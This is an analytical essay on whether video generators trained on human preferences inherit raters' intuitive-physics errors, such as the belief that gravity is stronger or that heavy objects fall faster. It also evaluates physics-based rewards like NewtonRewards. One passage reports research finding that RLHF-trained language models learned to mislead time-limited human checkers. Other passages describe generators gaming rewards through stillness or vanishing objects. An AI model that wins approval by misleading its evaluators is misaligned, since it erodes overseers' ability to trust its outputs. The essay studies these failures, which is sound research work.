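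These rates are for difficult material, because the researchers chose source videos that show a clear physical process. The experts annotated only generated clips, so there is no baseline for how often they would have found a "glitch" in real footage.

In both third-person and first-person clips, the most common fault was an object whose texture or fine detail changed abruptly from frame to frame. The next most common in third-person clips was a material that behaved wrongly, such as a liquid acting like a solid. In first-person clips, it was an object that appeared, vanished or turned into something else. Errors of gravity, inertia and momentum, which were a separate category, were not among the top two in either view.

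Generators may seldom get forces badly wrong, but *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* found that objects in most models' videos fall far too slowly, so the experts may have missed such errors. Slow-motion replay would have helped them see a texture flicker, but it would have helped little with judging gravity, because slowing down a clip makes every fall look too slow.

To estimate roughly how often gross faults could settle a rater's choice, suppose a rater compares two Kling clips, each with a 73.8% chance of containing a glitch that an expert would find. Both clips would contain a glitch in 54% of pairs, exactly one would in 39%, and neither would in 7%. If raters were as observant as the experts, subtle errors would rarely be the only physical difference to judge. At a failure rate of 20%, however, neither clip would contain a glitch in 64% of pairs, so subtle errors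 could decide about nine times as many votes as at 73.8%. All five generators in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may already fail less often.

Ordinary raters are less observant than that. Viewers' J for Kling's third-person clips was 24.9%. If they accept 90% of glitch-free clips, they accept about 65% of clips with a clear glitch, and would see nothing wrong with either clip in about half of all pairs. That share would be roughly a third if they accept 75% of glitch-free clips, and two-thirds if they accept all of them. In these pairs, the gross faults don't affect the vote, which depends instead on picture quality, liveliness or small differences in motion.

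The calculation treats the two clips as independent, but clips made from the same prompt probably tend to fail together. Professional annotators may also be more careful than the untrained viewers were. Still, the calculation suggests that developers can't assume raters' subtler preferences are harmless just because current generators make larger mistakes.

### Asking about physics on its own

Raters might do better with a narrower question. For *VIDEOPHY*, Bansal and colleagues asked the same annotators whether a clip matched its caption and whether it showed physical commonsense. The annotators agreed 75% of the time about the caption and 70% about the physics. The researchers took the lower figure to mean that people find physics more subjective.

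Agreement of 70% does not establish how often the annotators were right. Two people who each judge correctly with probability p, and whose mistakes are independent on each clip, agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². They therefore agree on about 70% of clips whether each is right 82% of the time or wrong 82% of the time. Raters are unlikely to be wrong about most videos, but they could be wrong that often about a particular kind of event, such as a marble levelling out at the bottom of a ramp.

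In *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal and colleagues had annotators judge physics as a separate task with the prompt hidden, because they were concerned that seeing it might influence those judgements. Annotators scored physical commonsense from 1 to 5 and described any behaviour that violated physical reality. They also marked specific physical rules as "followed", "violated" or "cannot be determined". The third option matters for physics that people judge badly, because a rater who can't tell whether a spinning object has kept the right angular momentum can decline to answer. With a forced choice, the rater's guess would be recorded as a label.

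The study covered 197 kinds of real-world action, and raters most often marked conservation laws as violated, according to Reka's account. This result depends both on how often generators break each law and on how often raters notice. Suppose a generator lets matter vanish in 40% of clips and raters notice four times in five. They would report the fault in 32% of clips. If the generator also gets the speeds after a collision wrong in 60% of clips, but raters notice only three times in ten, they would report that fault in 18%. Vanishing matter would then look more common in the labels even though it is rarer. The laboratory results make such a reversal plausible, since about half the time viewers accepted balls that left a collision 50% too fast.

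Hiding the prompt from raters may remove information they need to judge the physics. Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsLENS*, tested whether generators follow properties that viewers can't see in the first frame. They gave four generators a frame from a robot video and a description of the scene. In 30 of their 110 prompts, the description gave an object an unexpected property, such as liquid as thick as molasses in an ordinary teapot, or an unexpected mass for an object that the robot had to push.

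Annotators rated the plausibility of each clip's visible physics from 1 to 4 and separately scored whether the outcome showed the stated property. Of the 119 clips with an unexpected property, they rated 47 as mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those didn't show the property. When the tea was supposed to be as thick as molasses, all four generators produced plausible pours in which it didn't look thick at all, and one of these clips received the highest plausibility score.

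The annotators' ratings were correct, because ordinary tea does pour that way. But if a developer trained a generator on the plausibility score alone, an ordinary pour would get as much reward as a thick one, and training would not teach the generator to follow the physics in the prompt. The two scores also diverged in the other direction, as annotators found the physics implausible in 15 of the 28 clips that did show the stated property.

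Plausibility scores can also favour clips in which almost nothing happens. Milkey and colleagues found that one generator, MAGI, had the highest average plausibility on these prompts but completed only 6.7% of the tasks, because its robots often stayed nearly still. Annotators gave one such clip full marks. MAGI produced 21 of the 34 plausible clips that ignored the stated property, but 13 of the other generators' 26 plausible clips ignored it too. The scoring procedure may also have encouraged high marks, since annotators had to describe and classify a fault whenever they gave less than the top score. Training on VideoAlign similarly reduced the movement in a generator's videos to almost nothing.

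The score for hidden properties also depends on human intuition. To judge whether a robot is pushing something heavy, an annotator has to know how a heavy object should move, and people make systematic errors about this. The benchmark has no recording of the same robot pushing the same object at the stated weight for comparison. If annotators expect weight to slow an object more than it does, a generator would score best by exaggerating the effect.

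### When people's answers are the answer key

Most of these studies treat human labels as correct, so a benchmark built on those labels cannot reveal an error that the labellers share. If most labellers think polystyrene falls too fast in a physically accurate video, the benchmark will record the video as faulty and penalize a metric that measures the fall accurately.

Researchers usually check human labels for consistency, which a shared bias does not lower. Suppose that the clips in a benchmark differ in true physical quality, with a variance of 1. A shared bias makes all raters favour some clips over others regardless of that quality, which adds a variance of 0.5. Each rater also adds independent noise with a variance of 1. If a panel of n raters averages its scores, then

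correlation between two panels = 1.5 / (1.5 + 1/n)

correlation between a panel and the truth = 1 / √(1.5 + 1/n)

Two panels of three raters correlate at 0.82 with each other and at 0.74 with the truth. With thirty raters in each panel, the correlation between panels rises to 0.98, but the correlation with the truth rises only to 0.81, and adding more raters cannot raise it above 0.82. A metric that measured the physics perfectly would also correlate at most 0.82 with these raters' scores, while one that had learned their bias could get close to 1.

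*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which presents an automatic metric, is a typical case. Its pilot study collected three sets of student ratings for each of 50 generated videos. Of the four qualities rated, physics had the lowest agreement, but the reported intraclass correlation was still 0.84, meaning that most of the variation in scores came from differences between videos rather than between raters. The paper concludes that such ratings are reliable enough to test how well its metric matches human judgment. Comparing raters with one another can reveal careless rating, but it can't reveal a misconception that they share.

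Training and screening annotators can make their labels more consistent without making them more accurate. *PhyGround* showed every annotator three worked examples with the reasoning behind each score, and kept the ratings of 352 of its 459 annotators after quality control. The examples should help annotators use the scale in the same way, but they also teach the researchers' standards, including any mistaken ones.

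AI judges trained on human ratings can learn the raters' mistakes. Bansal and colleagues used half of the prompts in *VIDEOPHY* to test video generators and the other half to train an automatic evaluator. One person judged whether each training video followed the laws of physics, and the researchers trained the evaluator to match that person's yes-or-no answer, whether or not it was right.

In some newer benchmarks, an AI labels each video first and people then check its labels. *PhyRubric* (2026) used an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent had to zoom in on the main event at the full frame rate, and it could pass an item only if it could point to frames that showed it. This inspection is stricter than most raters' and should catch brief faults that people miss at normal speed. But the human checkers can correct only the errors they recognise. If the agent passed a ball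 falling at half gravity and the checker found the fall natural, the wrong label would stand.

Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhyMetric*, avoid part of the difficulty by writing eight yes-or-no questions for each of 1,115 scenes and deciding on the correct answers before anyone generates a video. For a scene in which someone slices a tomato, the questions include whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato comes apart afterwards. An AI judge, rather than a human viewer, answers each question from a few frames around the relevant moment, and the clip's score is the share of answers that match the expected ones.

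The drawback is that the questions concern consequences that are easy to see. A video of a ball falling at half gravity would pass questions about whether the ball moves downwards and hits the floor, and a few frames may not be enough to show how quickly it accelerates. Generators did well on several types of question, including those about motion and direction, where average scores were above 79%. Meng and colleagues take this to mean that generators capture coarse patterns of movement, but the scores are not evidence that objects move at the right speed.

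Meng and colleagues compared the AI judges with human annotators. Fifty annotators answered the same questions for 100 scenes, and the correlation between their scores and the judges' scores never exceeded 0.293. The judges may have been wrong where the two disagreed, though some of the disagreement could come from errors that the annotators shared and the judges avoided. Because the questions are so simple, judge error is the more likely explanation for most scenes, but the correlation alone can't confirm this.

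A change that improves a judge by one standard can worsen it by the other. When Meng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of the physics to expect in each scene, its accuracy on the fixed answers fell from 73.9% to 72.3%, while its correlation with people rose from 0.216 to 0.250. Both changes are small, but a developer who selected judges by their agreement with people would keep the description even though it lowered accuracy on the fixed answers.

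Meng and colleagues also tested whether a general question about realism, the kind that raters often receive, could replace the specific ones. When they replaced each question with "Is this video physically plausible?", every AI judge's accuracy fell to about 50%. This drop is only weak evidence against general questions. Half of the expected answers are "yes" and half are "no", so a judge that gives one verdict on the whole clip will be right about half the time, however good the verdict is. Correlations with human judgments are a fairer comparison, and they were mixed. Without the added descriptions, the general question did slightly better than the specific ones for one judge (0.192 against 0.165) and worse for GPT-5.4 (0.121 against 0.216).

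Recordings of real events make it possible to check generated video without relying on raters' beliefs about physics. For the Physics-IQ benchmark, presented in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026), researchers filmed physical experiments and showed generators only the beginning, either a single frame or three seconds of video. The generators had to continue the scene for five more seconds, which can be compared with the rest of the recording. If a ball lands late in the generated version, the comparison shows the error even when every viewer finds the fall natural.

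A recording can be too strict in other cases. A pile of blocks might collapse in several equally physical ways, but the camera captured only one. Filming many phenomena also takes time. *PhysInOne* (2026) lists 71 basic everyday physical phenomena, including objects held in balance by wind and gravity. Perception researchers have tested viewers thoroughly on only a few kinds of motion, mainly falls, collisions, throws, ramps and pendulums. For most of the other phenomena, there is little evidence about which errors raters would miss or which way their preferences would lean.

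## Whether training carries raters' errors into the model

The errors that psychologists have measured affect a generator only if preference training passes them on. The mathematics of training shows how that could happen and what might prevent it. Direct evidence is more limited, because few researchers have measured generated motion before and after training on people's choices.

### How each kind of error changes the generator

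With the usual penalty for drifting away from the original generator, the ideal solution for each prompt is

new probability of a clip ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

Random noise flattens the reward without moving its peak. Suppose 80% of raters would choose the correct fall, but raters press the wrong button one time in five. The share of votes for the correct fall drops to 68%, and the reward gap between the two clips shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. For this pair, that has the same effect as raising β from 1 to about 1.8. The generator still moves towards the correct fall, but not as far.

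When raters can't tell different accelerations apart, they reward them equally, so training leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Real raters do reject extreme falls, though, so the reward is flat only within a range. For a wooden ball, the students in Padua accepted accelerations from about 6 to 12 metres per second squared. If a generator's falls average 9.81 with a standard deviation of 2, and training eliminates every fall outside that range, the average drops slightly, to about 9.4, because the range excludes more fast falls than slow ones.

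Shared bias moves the peak itself, so the generator earns the most for a particular wrong motion.

### A worked example with gravity

Suppose the same generator learns from raters like the online viewers that Intara and Gureckis tested. The strengths of gravity that those viewers chose had a mean of 16.2 and a standard deviation of 8.6. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward is the logarithm of the curve that describes how natural each strength looks. Treating that curve as a bell curve gives a simple result:

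trained average = m + (M − m) × s² / (s² + βS²)

Here m and s are the mean and spread of the generator's original falls, and M and S are the mean and spread of the viewers' choices. When β is 1, the average moves about 5% of the way from 9.81 to 16.2, to 10.1. When β is 0.1, it moves 35% of the way, to 12.1. When β is 0.01, it reaches 15.2. A ball dropped from 1.5 metres would land about one frame early at 12.1 and nearly three frames early at 15.2.

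Real generators start from a much lower value. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* reports average accelerations between 0.38 and 2.27 for the generators it tested, assuming the videos' frame rates are correct. One open model, Wan 5B, averaged 1.81. The table adds a generator that starts at 1.81, with an assumed spread of 1.

| β | Average after starting at 9.81 | Average after starting at 1.81 |
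|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| 0.001 | 16.1 | 15.2 |

Training on biased ratings improves the slow generator until its gravity overshoots the correct value. A developer who happened to stop at a β of 0.01 would measure nearly perfect gravity and might conclude that the raters were accurate.

Published values of β don't fit on this scale. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) set β to 500, but in a formula where it multiplies small prediction errors. They also stopped training early because it was unstable, and a generator whose training stops early may be far from the ideal solution.

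The viewer figures are uncertain too. The spread of 8.6 combines differences between people, each person's own uncertainty and careless clicks. If closer agreement among raters halved the spread, the average at a β of 0.1 would be 14.2 rather than 12.1. Using the viewers' median of 14.5 instead of their mean would lower the average to 11.5.

If the viewers misjudged the size of the ball rather than the strength of gravity, the generator would learn to make things fall too fast only in videos where raters make the same mistake about size.

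A model can have the correct average gravity and still make heavy objects fall faster than light ones. Suppose raters think heavy objects should fall at 11.8 metres per second squared and light ones at 7.8, each with a spread of 4, and the generator starts at 9.81 for both. At a β of 0.1, heavy objects end up at 11.2 and light ones at 8.4. The average over equal numbers of each would be 9.8, so a benchmark that reports only that average would miss the error. But if both objects dropped 1.5 metres side by side, the heavy one would land two frames earlier. Most of the students in Padua had a bias in this direction, and the evidence for it is more consistent than the evidence that people prefer strong gravity in general.

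### Reasons the effect may be small

Raters judge much more than physics. The guidelines that Liu and colleagues gave their annotators list six criteria for motion quality, and motion is one of three qualities that their reward model scores. If the three qualities and the six criteria were weighted equally, physical accuracy would make up one-eighteenth of the total reward. Dividing a reward by 18 has the same effect as multiplying β by 18, so in the worked example the average at a β of 0.1 would be 10.0 instead of 12.1. A developer could restore the full effect by training with a much weaker penalty, but the generator might deteriorate in other ways first. Liu and colleagues found that too much DPO caused "a significant deterioration in model quality".

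A single vote on a whole clip also obscures which parts the rater preferred. When Wu and colleagues asked people to compare clips one second at a time, both clips won at least one segment in more than 60% of pairs. If those annotators had cast one vote per pair, the winning clip would have received credit for its worst moments as well as its best, so a badly timed fall might have been rewarded because of something that happened three seconds later.

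Gross glitches weaken the bias but do not necessarily remove it. Suppose they determine half of all votes and are unrelated to gravity. If 70% of raters would otherwise choose the faster fall, it now gets 60% of the votes, and the gap in reward drops from 0.85 to 0.41. The bias is about half as strong but still favors the faster fall. Glitches can also depend on motion. If a generator makes more mistakes in fast scenes, raters have a reason to vote for slow ones, even if they have no opinion about speed.

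Pretraining on real footage should also limit how much raters' errors affect the model. In *Proprio*, Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026) tested what a generator has learned from such footage by adding noise to a clip and measuring how accurately the generator predicted how to remove it. A smaller error suggests that the clip fits the patterns the generator has learned. They paired real videos with physically flawed versions made by the same generator, and the error was smaller for the real video in 82.2% of pairs. A penalty for diverging from the original generator would help preserve that knowledge.

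This protection has limits. The generated clips in that test contained physical failures, so the result doesn't show that a generator would favour gravity of 9.81 m/s² over 7 m/s². For falls, staying close to pretraining could even preserve an error, because objects fall too slowly in most models' videos.

*CoRe* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It trained a reward model on preference pairs, froze it, and then trained a generator to raise its score. Without the ordinary training loss as an anchor, the generator's videos began to blur after about 15 steps and had collapsed by step 100. With the anchor, the generator lasted 1,000 steps and its score rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but a measure of movement fell from 68.06 to 27.78. At step 500 the reward model scored generated clips 0.753 on average and real ones 0.554. The anchor slowed the damage but did not keep the generator close to real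 footage. These failures came from weaknesses in the reward model, which may have had little to do with raters' errors.

### What changed after preference training

The clearest before-and-after results measure how much things move, not whether they move correctly. Wu and colleagues generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts and asked people which they preferred. After dropping ties, they used the remaining pairs, about 10,000, to train the generator with DPO. Picture quality and smoothness improved, but a standard measure of movement fell from 83.69 to 72.55 on prompts about human action and from 84.16 to 80.25 on a second set of prompts.

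Their explanation is that this generator, like many others, made clean clips when little moved and flawed clips when a lot moved. People chose the clean clips, so the generator learned to produce less motion.

The researchers then built pairs of clips with nearly the same motion but different details by adding noise to a real video and having the generator restore it twice. After training on these pairs, the movement score for human action was 79.95, or 84.73 when annotators also judged each second separately. Most of the loss therefore came from the comparisons people saw, not from DPO itself.

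Wu and colleagues also reversed some of the second-by-second labels at random. Reversing 40% of them lowered the visual-quality score from 0.376 to 0.250, but the movement score fell only from 85.38 to 84.27. This fits the theory that random label errors weaken training, while a consistent preference shifts what the model learns in a particular direction. However, this is a weak test because pairs with matching motion gave the generator little information about movement even with correct labels.

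These experiments are good evidence that training can pass on a preference shared by most raters to the generator, but they don't show that it passed on an error in intuitive physics. The raters were right that clips with less movement had fewer faults, and the movement score doesn't distinguish correct motion from incorrect motion. Falls may have become slower along with everything else, but the reported scores don't measure the timing of falls.

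*PhyDetEx* (2025) is more directly about physics, although it used AI judges instead of people. It trained a video generator with DPO on labels from a general vision-language model. The generator's videos matched their prompts better, but their physical commonsense got worse. Both improved when the labels came from a version of the same model specially trained in physics, so the quality of the labels evidently affected the generator's physics. However, physical commonsense is a judgement of plausibility, so the result can't show whether the motion became more accurate where human intuition is wrong.

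Other comparisons have the same problem. *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation* (2025) uses two benchmarks of physical plausibility to test baselines that include untrained base models and ordinary DPO. If the judges on such a benchmark shared the raters' errors, a generator that had learned those errors could score well.

*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* reports that after post-training, the score of NVIDIA's smaller model on text prompts rose from 0.782 to 0.804 for subjects such as robotics, driving and physics. The comparison covers every stage of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on people's choices. The score also comes from questions about what each video shows, which is a poor way to detect a fall that lasts a few frames too long.

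In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) trained world models on choices between two imagined sequences of events and measured the models' accuracy against the known rules of small simulated worlds, such as mazes and sliding-tile puzzles. In the first experiment, a program with access to the true rules always chose the more accurate sequence. After a million choices, the model of a 10-by-10 maze had an error of 0.0001, compared with 0.0003 for a model trained on 1,000 correct examples. A world model can therefore learn accurate dynamics from preferences, although inefficiently.

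Raters' votes could carry inaccurate dynamics into the model in the same way. The method uses the world model's own log-probability for a sequence as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, rather than the output of a separate reward model. With enough votes, the world model's probabilities would therefore match the raters' sense of what looks natural. If those votes came from viewers like the ones in the gravity example, the model's average gravity would approach 16.2, with no penalty to prevent this.

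Bhamidipaty and colleagues want raters to catch only "coarse, obvious violations", such as an agent passing through a wall, and explicitly exclude subtler laws. They also direct questions to where the world model is least certain, which raised its accuracy on 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2% with 1,600 labels. Human intuition is probably good enough to catch such obvious violations.

None of these studies traces a known intuitive-physics error from raters into a generator, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. The argument that training passes on such errors combines psychologists' finding that viewers share certain errors with Wu and colleagues' finding that a different kind of shared preference survives training.

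### Whether AI judges pick up raters' habits

An error could also reach the generator through a reward model trained on human ratings. Wu and colleagues tested whether two such models favor still videos. They made a frozen version of each of 10,000 generated videos by repeating a single frame. VisionReward chose the frozen version about 70% of the time, while Liu and colleagues' reward model chose it about 20% of the time.

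The likely reason is how each judge combines its scores. VisionReward scores many separate qualities and learns how to weight them by predicting which videos people preferred overall. In its training data, people tended to prefer videos in which objects moved less, so its formula gives lower scores to videos with more movement. Liu and colleagues' model weights its three qualities equally, so people's overall preferences can't change the weights. Wu and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, but it suggests that a judge can acquire a bias from people's overall preferences even when it scores each quality separately.

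Even with equal weights, training on Liu and colleagues' reward model alone left one generator's videos almost still. A reward model can score moving videos higher in a simple comparison and still reward stillness once a generator is trained to maximize its scores.

*PHYPROBE* offers evidence that physics judges learn their own annotators' standards. It compared two judges on two sets of human ratings. The judge trained on the first set had a rank correlation of 0.359 with those ratings and 0.235 with the second set. The judge trained on the second set had a correlation of 0.462 with its own ratings and 0.197 with the first set. If both had learned to detect the same physical faults, neither should have had such an advantage on its own set. But the two sets contain different videos, so the judges may have learned to recognise familiar material instead of copying their annotators' mistakes.

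Some judges are probably too inaccurate to pass raters' subtle errors on to the model. In a test of 50 pairs for *WorldPhy*, an older judge of physical plausibility called VideoCon-Physics predicted people's preferences 26 times, about what chance would give. On the five-second clips with matching motion, Wu and colleagues found that VisionReward agreed with people 62% of the time and Liu and colleagues' model 60%. Such inaccurate judges may dilute people's biases, but they also lose some of people's good judgements and add errors of their own.

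Agreement with people can't reveal a bias the judge inherited from them, so a better test would have the judge compare pairs of simulated clips that differ only in their physics. If people prefer a polystyrene ball that falls too slowly, and a judge trained on their ratings does too, the judge has probably learned the error. Researchers would also have to test the same judge before its training on the ratings, since its original training data also came from people and could already have introduced the error.

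### What theory says about mistaken raters

Much of the work on reward learning assumes that people want the right outcome and choose it imperfectly. A common way to express this adds a rationality parameter, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(k × (r(A) − r(B)))

When k is zero, people guess, and when k is very large, they always choose the clip with the higher reward. For any positive k, most people choose the clip with the higher reward, so an algorithm that makes this assumption will treat a shared mistake as a preference.

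*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises using one fixed value of k for all comparisons, because biases depend on the situation. It uses a language model to look for comparisons in which psychologists would expect people to choose badly, then changes how the algorithm interprets those answers. This improved reward learning even when the detection was imperfect. For video, a developer might give less weight to votes about falling polystyrene and full weight to votes about objects that vanish. The approach depends on knowing which judgements to distrust, and nobody has measured how accurate people's judgements are for most kinds of motion.

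Votes alone may not reveal why people chose as they did. A viewer who prefers gravity of 14.5 m/s² may enjoy fast falls, may believe that gravity is that strong, or may think the ball is two-thirds of its intended size. The vote is the same in each case, but the appropriate reward is different. A film studio might want to satisfy the viewer who enjoys fast falls, while a robotics company would want to correct the one who is wrong about gravity. The viewer who misjudged the ball needs only clearer cues to its size.

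*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that estimates people's preferences together with their beliefs about how the world moves, and allows for those beliefs to be wrong. The paper also cites a 2021 finding that irrational choices can help an algorithm infer a person's goals, as long as the algorithm models the irrationality correctly. A rater's mistakes about gravity could help in the same way if the developer knew their cause.

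Training on human feedback can raise people's approval of a language model's answers without making the answers more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback for difficult reading questions and programming tasks, then had people check the answers in limited time. After training, people approved more of the answers and were more likely to accept wrong ones, but the models were no better at the tasks.

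Raters of video also have little time, and some physical errors are as hard for them to spot as a bug in unfamiliar code. The comparison with language models is imperfect, though, because those models became more convincing about answers that people could have checked with enough effort, while more time might not help a rater who believes that heavy things fall much faster than light ones.

### An experiment that could isolate the effect

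A decisive experiment would start with an error whose direction psychologists already know and which doesn't depend on the apparent size of the scene, such as the belief that heavy objects fall faster. Researchers could show a wooden ball and a polystyrene ball of the same size, dropped together from the same height, and divide the polystyrene ball's landing time by the wooden one's. Both balls are in the same shot, so scale and frame rate cancel out, as they do in the two-ball test from *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*.

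For the balls in Padua, air resistance makes the correct ratio about 1.06 over a drop of 2.2 metres. The accelerations that looked natural to the students imply a ratio of about 1.23. If a generator learned the students' bias, its ratio should therefore move from about 1.06 towards 1.23.

The researchers would first fine-tune a generator on simulated drops until it produced clean clips with a range of ratios above and below 1.06. They would then show raters pairs of clips that differed only in the ratio and ask which looked more natural. To detect a 55% preference reliably, they would need about 1,000 independent votes, enough to put 55% three standard errors from an even split. Votes from the same person are not independent, so the votes should come from many raters.

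Four copies of the generator would then go through identical training with different labels:

- the raters' actual votes
- correct labels from the simulator
- the raters' votes, shuffled at random
- labels from a program that always prefers the ratio closer to 1.23

If the copy trained on real votes moved towards 1.23 while the copy trained on correct labels stayed near 1.06, the raters' error would have reached the model. Training on the biased program's labels tests whether the training is strong enough to move the ratio. If even those labels left it unchanged, an unchanged ratio after training on human votes would not show that the raters' error stays out of the model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' experiment with a program in place of raters already provides most of what this check needs.

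Training on shuffled votes shows which effects occur regardless of the labels. This control matters because DPO can harm the generator when the clips in a pair are closely matched. Wu and colleagues blurred the centres of 5,195 photographs and found that an image generator's prediction error also rose in the areas they had left untouched. Training that pushes a generator away from a flawed clip can therefore make it worse at producing the parts that were correct in both clips.

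The same votes could train a reward model, and testing it on unseen pairs would show whether it gave higher rewards to 1.23. Comparing the reward model with the generator would help locate where a bias was lost. If only the reward model had the bias, the penalty or the pretraining probably kept the generator from acquiring it.

A positive result under these conditions would show only that training can carry raters' errors into the model. A second round should use ordinary generated clips, including any glitches, and ask raters the usual general question about motion quality. Repeating that round at several values of β would show how hard a developer has to train before the bias appears.

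Slowed-down footage would allow a similar test on real scenes. To stop a ranking model from favouring videos that barely move, *Diffusion-APO* (2026) made about 10,000 pairs, each matching a normal clip with an artificially slowed one of the same frame quality. Raters who judged such pairs could not choose by picture quality alone. A dropped ball played at 80% speed appears to fall under 64% of normal gravity, so researchers could test whether raters accept the slower fall and whether a generator trained on their votes produces slower falls.

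## Rewards computed from physical measurement

One way to keep raters' errors from reaching a generator through their votes is to compute the reward without raters. Le and colleagues' method, NewtonRewards, trains a generator on a penalty that software calculates from the motion in each clip, without a human or AI judge. A rater's belief that heavy things fall much faster than light ones therefore can't affect the penalty. But the method corrects only the errors its formula measures, and a generator can lower the penalty in ways the designers never intended.

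### How NewtonRewards works

Le and colleagues chose five motions with constant acceleration: free fall, a horizontal throw, an angled throw, and sliding down or up a ramp. They simulated 50,000 two-second clips for training, 10,000 of each motion, and another 10,000 clips for testing. A fixed camera showed every scene from the side. Half of the test clips used conditions outside the training range, such as faster throws or steeper ramps.

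They first gave an open generator, Open-Sora, ordinary supervised training on the simulated clips, so that it learned to continue a scene from a text description and four opening frames. The physics-based training came next. The generator produces a clip, and an optical-flow network estimates how far the content of each pixel moves from one frame to the next. This displacement stands in for velocity, v. Under constant acceleration, velocity changes by the same amount at every step, so the penalty is the squared difference between one change and the next:

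penalty = (v(t+1) − 2v(t) + v(t−1))²

Another network turns each frame into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A second penalty measures how far these numbers are from those for a simulated video of the same scene. Training lowers a weighted sum of the two penalties by backpropagating its gradient through both networks to the generator. Le and colleagues call the second penalty "mass conservation" because an object's appearance gives clues to its mass. But mass doesn't affect any of the five motions, and the penalty's main practical effect is to keep the object in the picture.

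They compared their method with three rewards from *PISA Experiments* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2025), which score how closely a clip's optical flow, depth or object outlines match those of a simulated clip. The table shows how much each method reduced errors on simulated clips, compared with supervised training alone. Negative numbers mean errors grew. The last column also includes two measures of how well the object's outline matched.

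| Training added | Position error | Speed error | Acceleration error | Average of five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonRewards, both terms | 12.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Constant-acceleration penalty only | 3.9% | 2.0% | 23.8% | 8.1% |
| Appearance term only | −1.0% | 0.0% | −0.2% | 0.3% |
| PISA optical flow | 5.1% | −0.3% | 18.1% | 7.6% |
| PISA depth | 1.7% | −3.0% | −4.2% | 0.4% |
| PISA outlines | −0.1% | −0.1% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

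NewtonRewards improved all five measures, which none of the PISA rewards did. But PISA's optical-flow reward reduced the acceleration error twice as much as NewtonRewards did, even though the NewtonRewards penalty targets acceleration. On test clips beyond the training range, NewtonRewards improved the five measures by an average of 8.6%.

The gains were much smaller on 361 real falls that Li and colleagues filmed. Position error fell by 1.1%, speed error by 2.4% and acceleration error by 1.4%. The overlap between the generated and real objects rose from 0.020 to 0.024, where 1 is a perfect match. Li and colleagues report that a version of Open-Sora with only supervised training on simulated drops reached an overlap of 0.139 on the same falls, with less than half the position error. The two teams gave their models different inputs and training scenes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests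 that the choice of training examples mattered more than the added penalty.

### Wrong motions with a penalty of zero

The penalty measures whether acceleration is constant, not whether its value is correct. The next table applies the formula to a few short sequences of speeds, in pixels per frame, and adds up the results.

| Speeds | Motion | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Correct fall | 0 |
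| 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | Fall at half gravity | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | Fall at constant speed | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Ball hanging in the air | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 0 | Correct fall that ends on the floor | 9 |

Viewers often accept half gravity and constant speed too, so for these errors the penalty is no stricter than the raters it replaces. In the last row, the formula penalizes the abrupt stop when a ball lands, even though that motion is correct. A fall from 1.5 metres takes only 0.55 seconds of a two-second clip, so correct clips can easily include a landing.

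When Le and colleagues left out the appearance term, the generators produced videos in which objects either barely moved or vanished, which lowered the vertical part of the penalty. The average speed of movement in the clips fell from 0.102 after supervised training to 0.034. With both terms it was 0.071, which the researchers take as a sign that the motion remained meaningful, though it is still 30% lower than after supervised training. Some of the lost movement may have been flicker that the flow network mistook for motion, but without the average speed in the simulated clips, it is hard to say whether 0.071 is an improvement.

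The formula's use of optical flow may encourage this behaviour. Flow records motion at fixed points in the picture and doesn't follow the ball. If a ball passes over a pixel in a single frame, the speeds there over three successive frames might be 0, 5 and 0, which gives a penalty of 100 even when the fall is perfect. A slower, smaller or absent ball would incur a smaller penalty.

### Where the right strength of gravity comes from

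Since the penalty doesn't favour any particular strength of gravity, the generator has to learn it from something else. The most likely source is the supervised training, because every simulated clip used 9.81 metres per second squared. The opening frames help too, because they show the effect of gravity. At 16 frames per second, four frames span 0.19 seconds, in which a ball falls about 17 centimetres from rest.

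The appearance term could in principle also supply the right magnitude. If the simulated ball has landed and the generated one is still in mid-air, their frames should produce different descriptions. In the experiments, though, this term alone left the speed error unchanged and made positions slightly less accurate. Combining it with the constant-acceleration penalty improved both, but probably in part because objects stopped vanishing.

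A developer therefore couldn't expect this method to fix a generator whose objects fall as slowly as they would on the Moon, because the penalty could make those falls smoother without making them faster.

### Comparing a clip with a simulated one

Li and colleagues' rewards don't have this gap, because they compare each clip with a simulated clip of the same event. Their optical-flow reward is the negative of the difference between the two flows. If the simulated ball has speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a correct fall scores 0, a half-gravity fall scores −3 and a fall at a constant speed of 2 scores −4.

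The only task was to take a picture of an object in mid-air and show it falling and hitting whatever lay below. Before training on this task, generators often left the object hanging, and a few made it rise. Supervised training on 5,000 simulated drops reduced Open-Sora's position error on the real falls from 0.175 to 0.076. Adding the optical-flow or depth reward lowered it to 0.067. Supervised training therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the improvement, and the reward for the rest.

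On simulated drops of familiar objects, the optical-flow reward cut the position error from 0.036 to 0.026 but worsened the overlap between outlines, which fell from 0.165 to 0.122. The supervised model's average error in landing time rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds when objects fell from greater heights or distances than in training.

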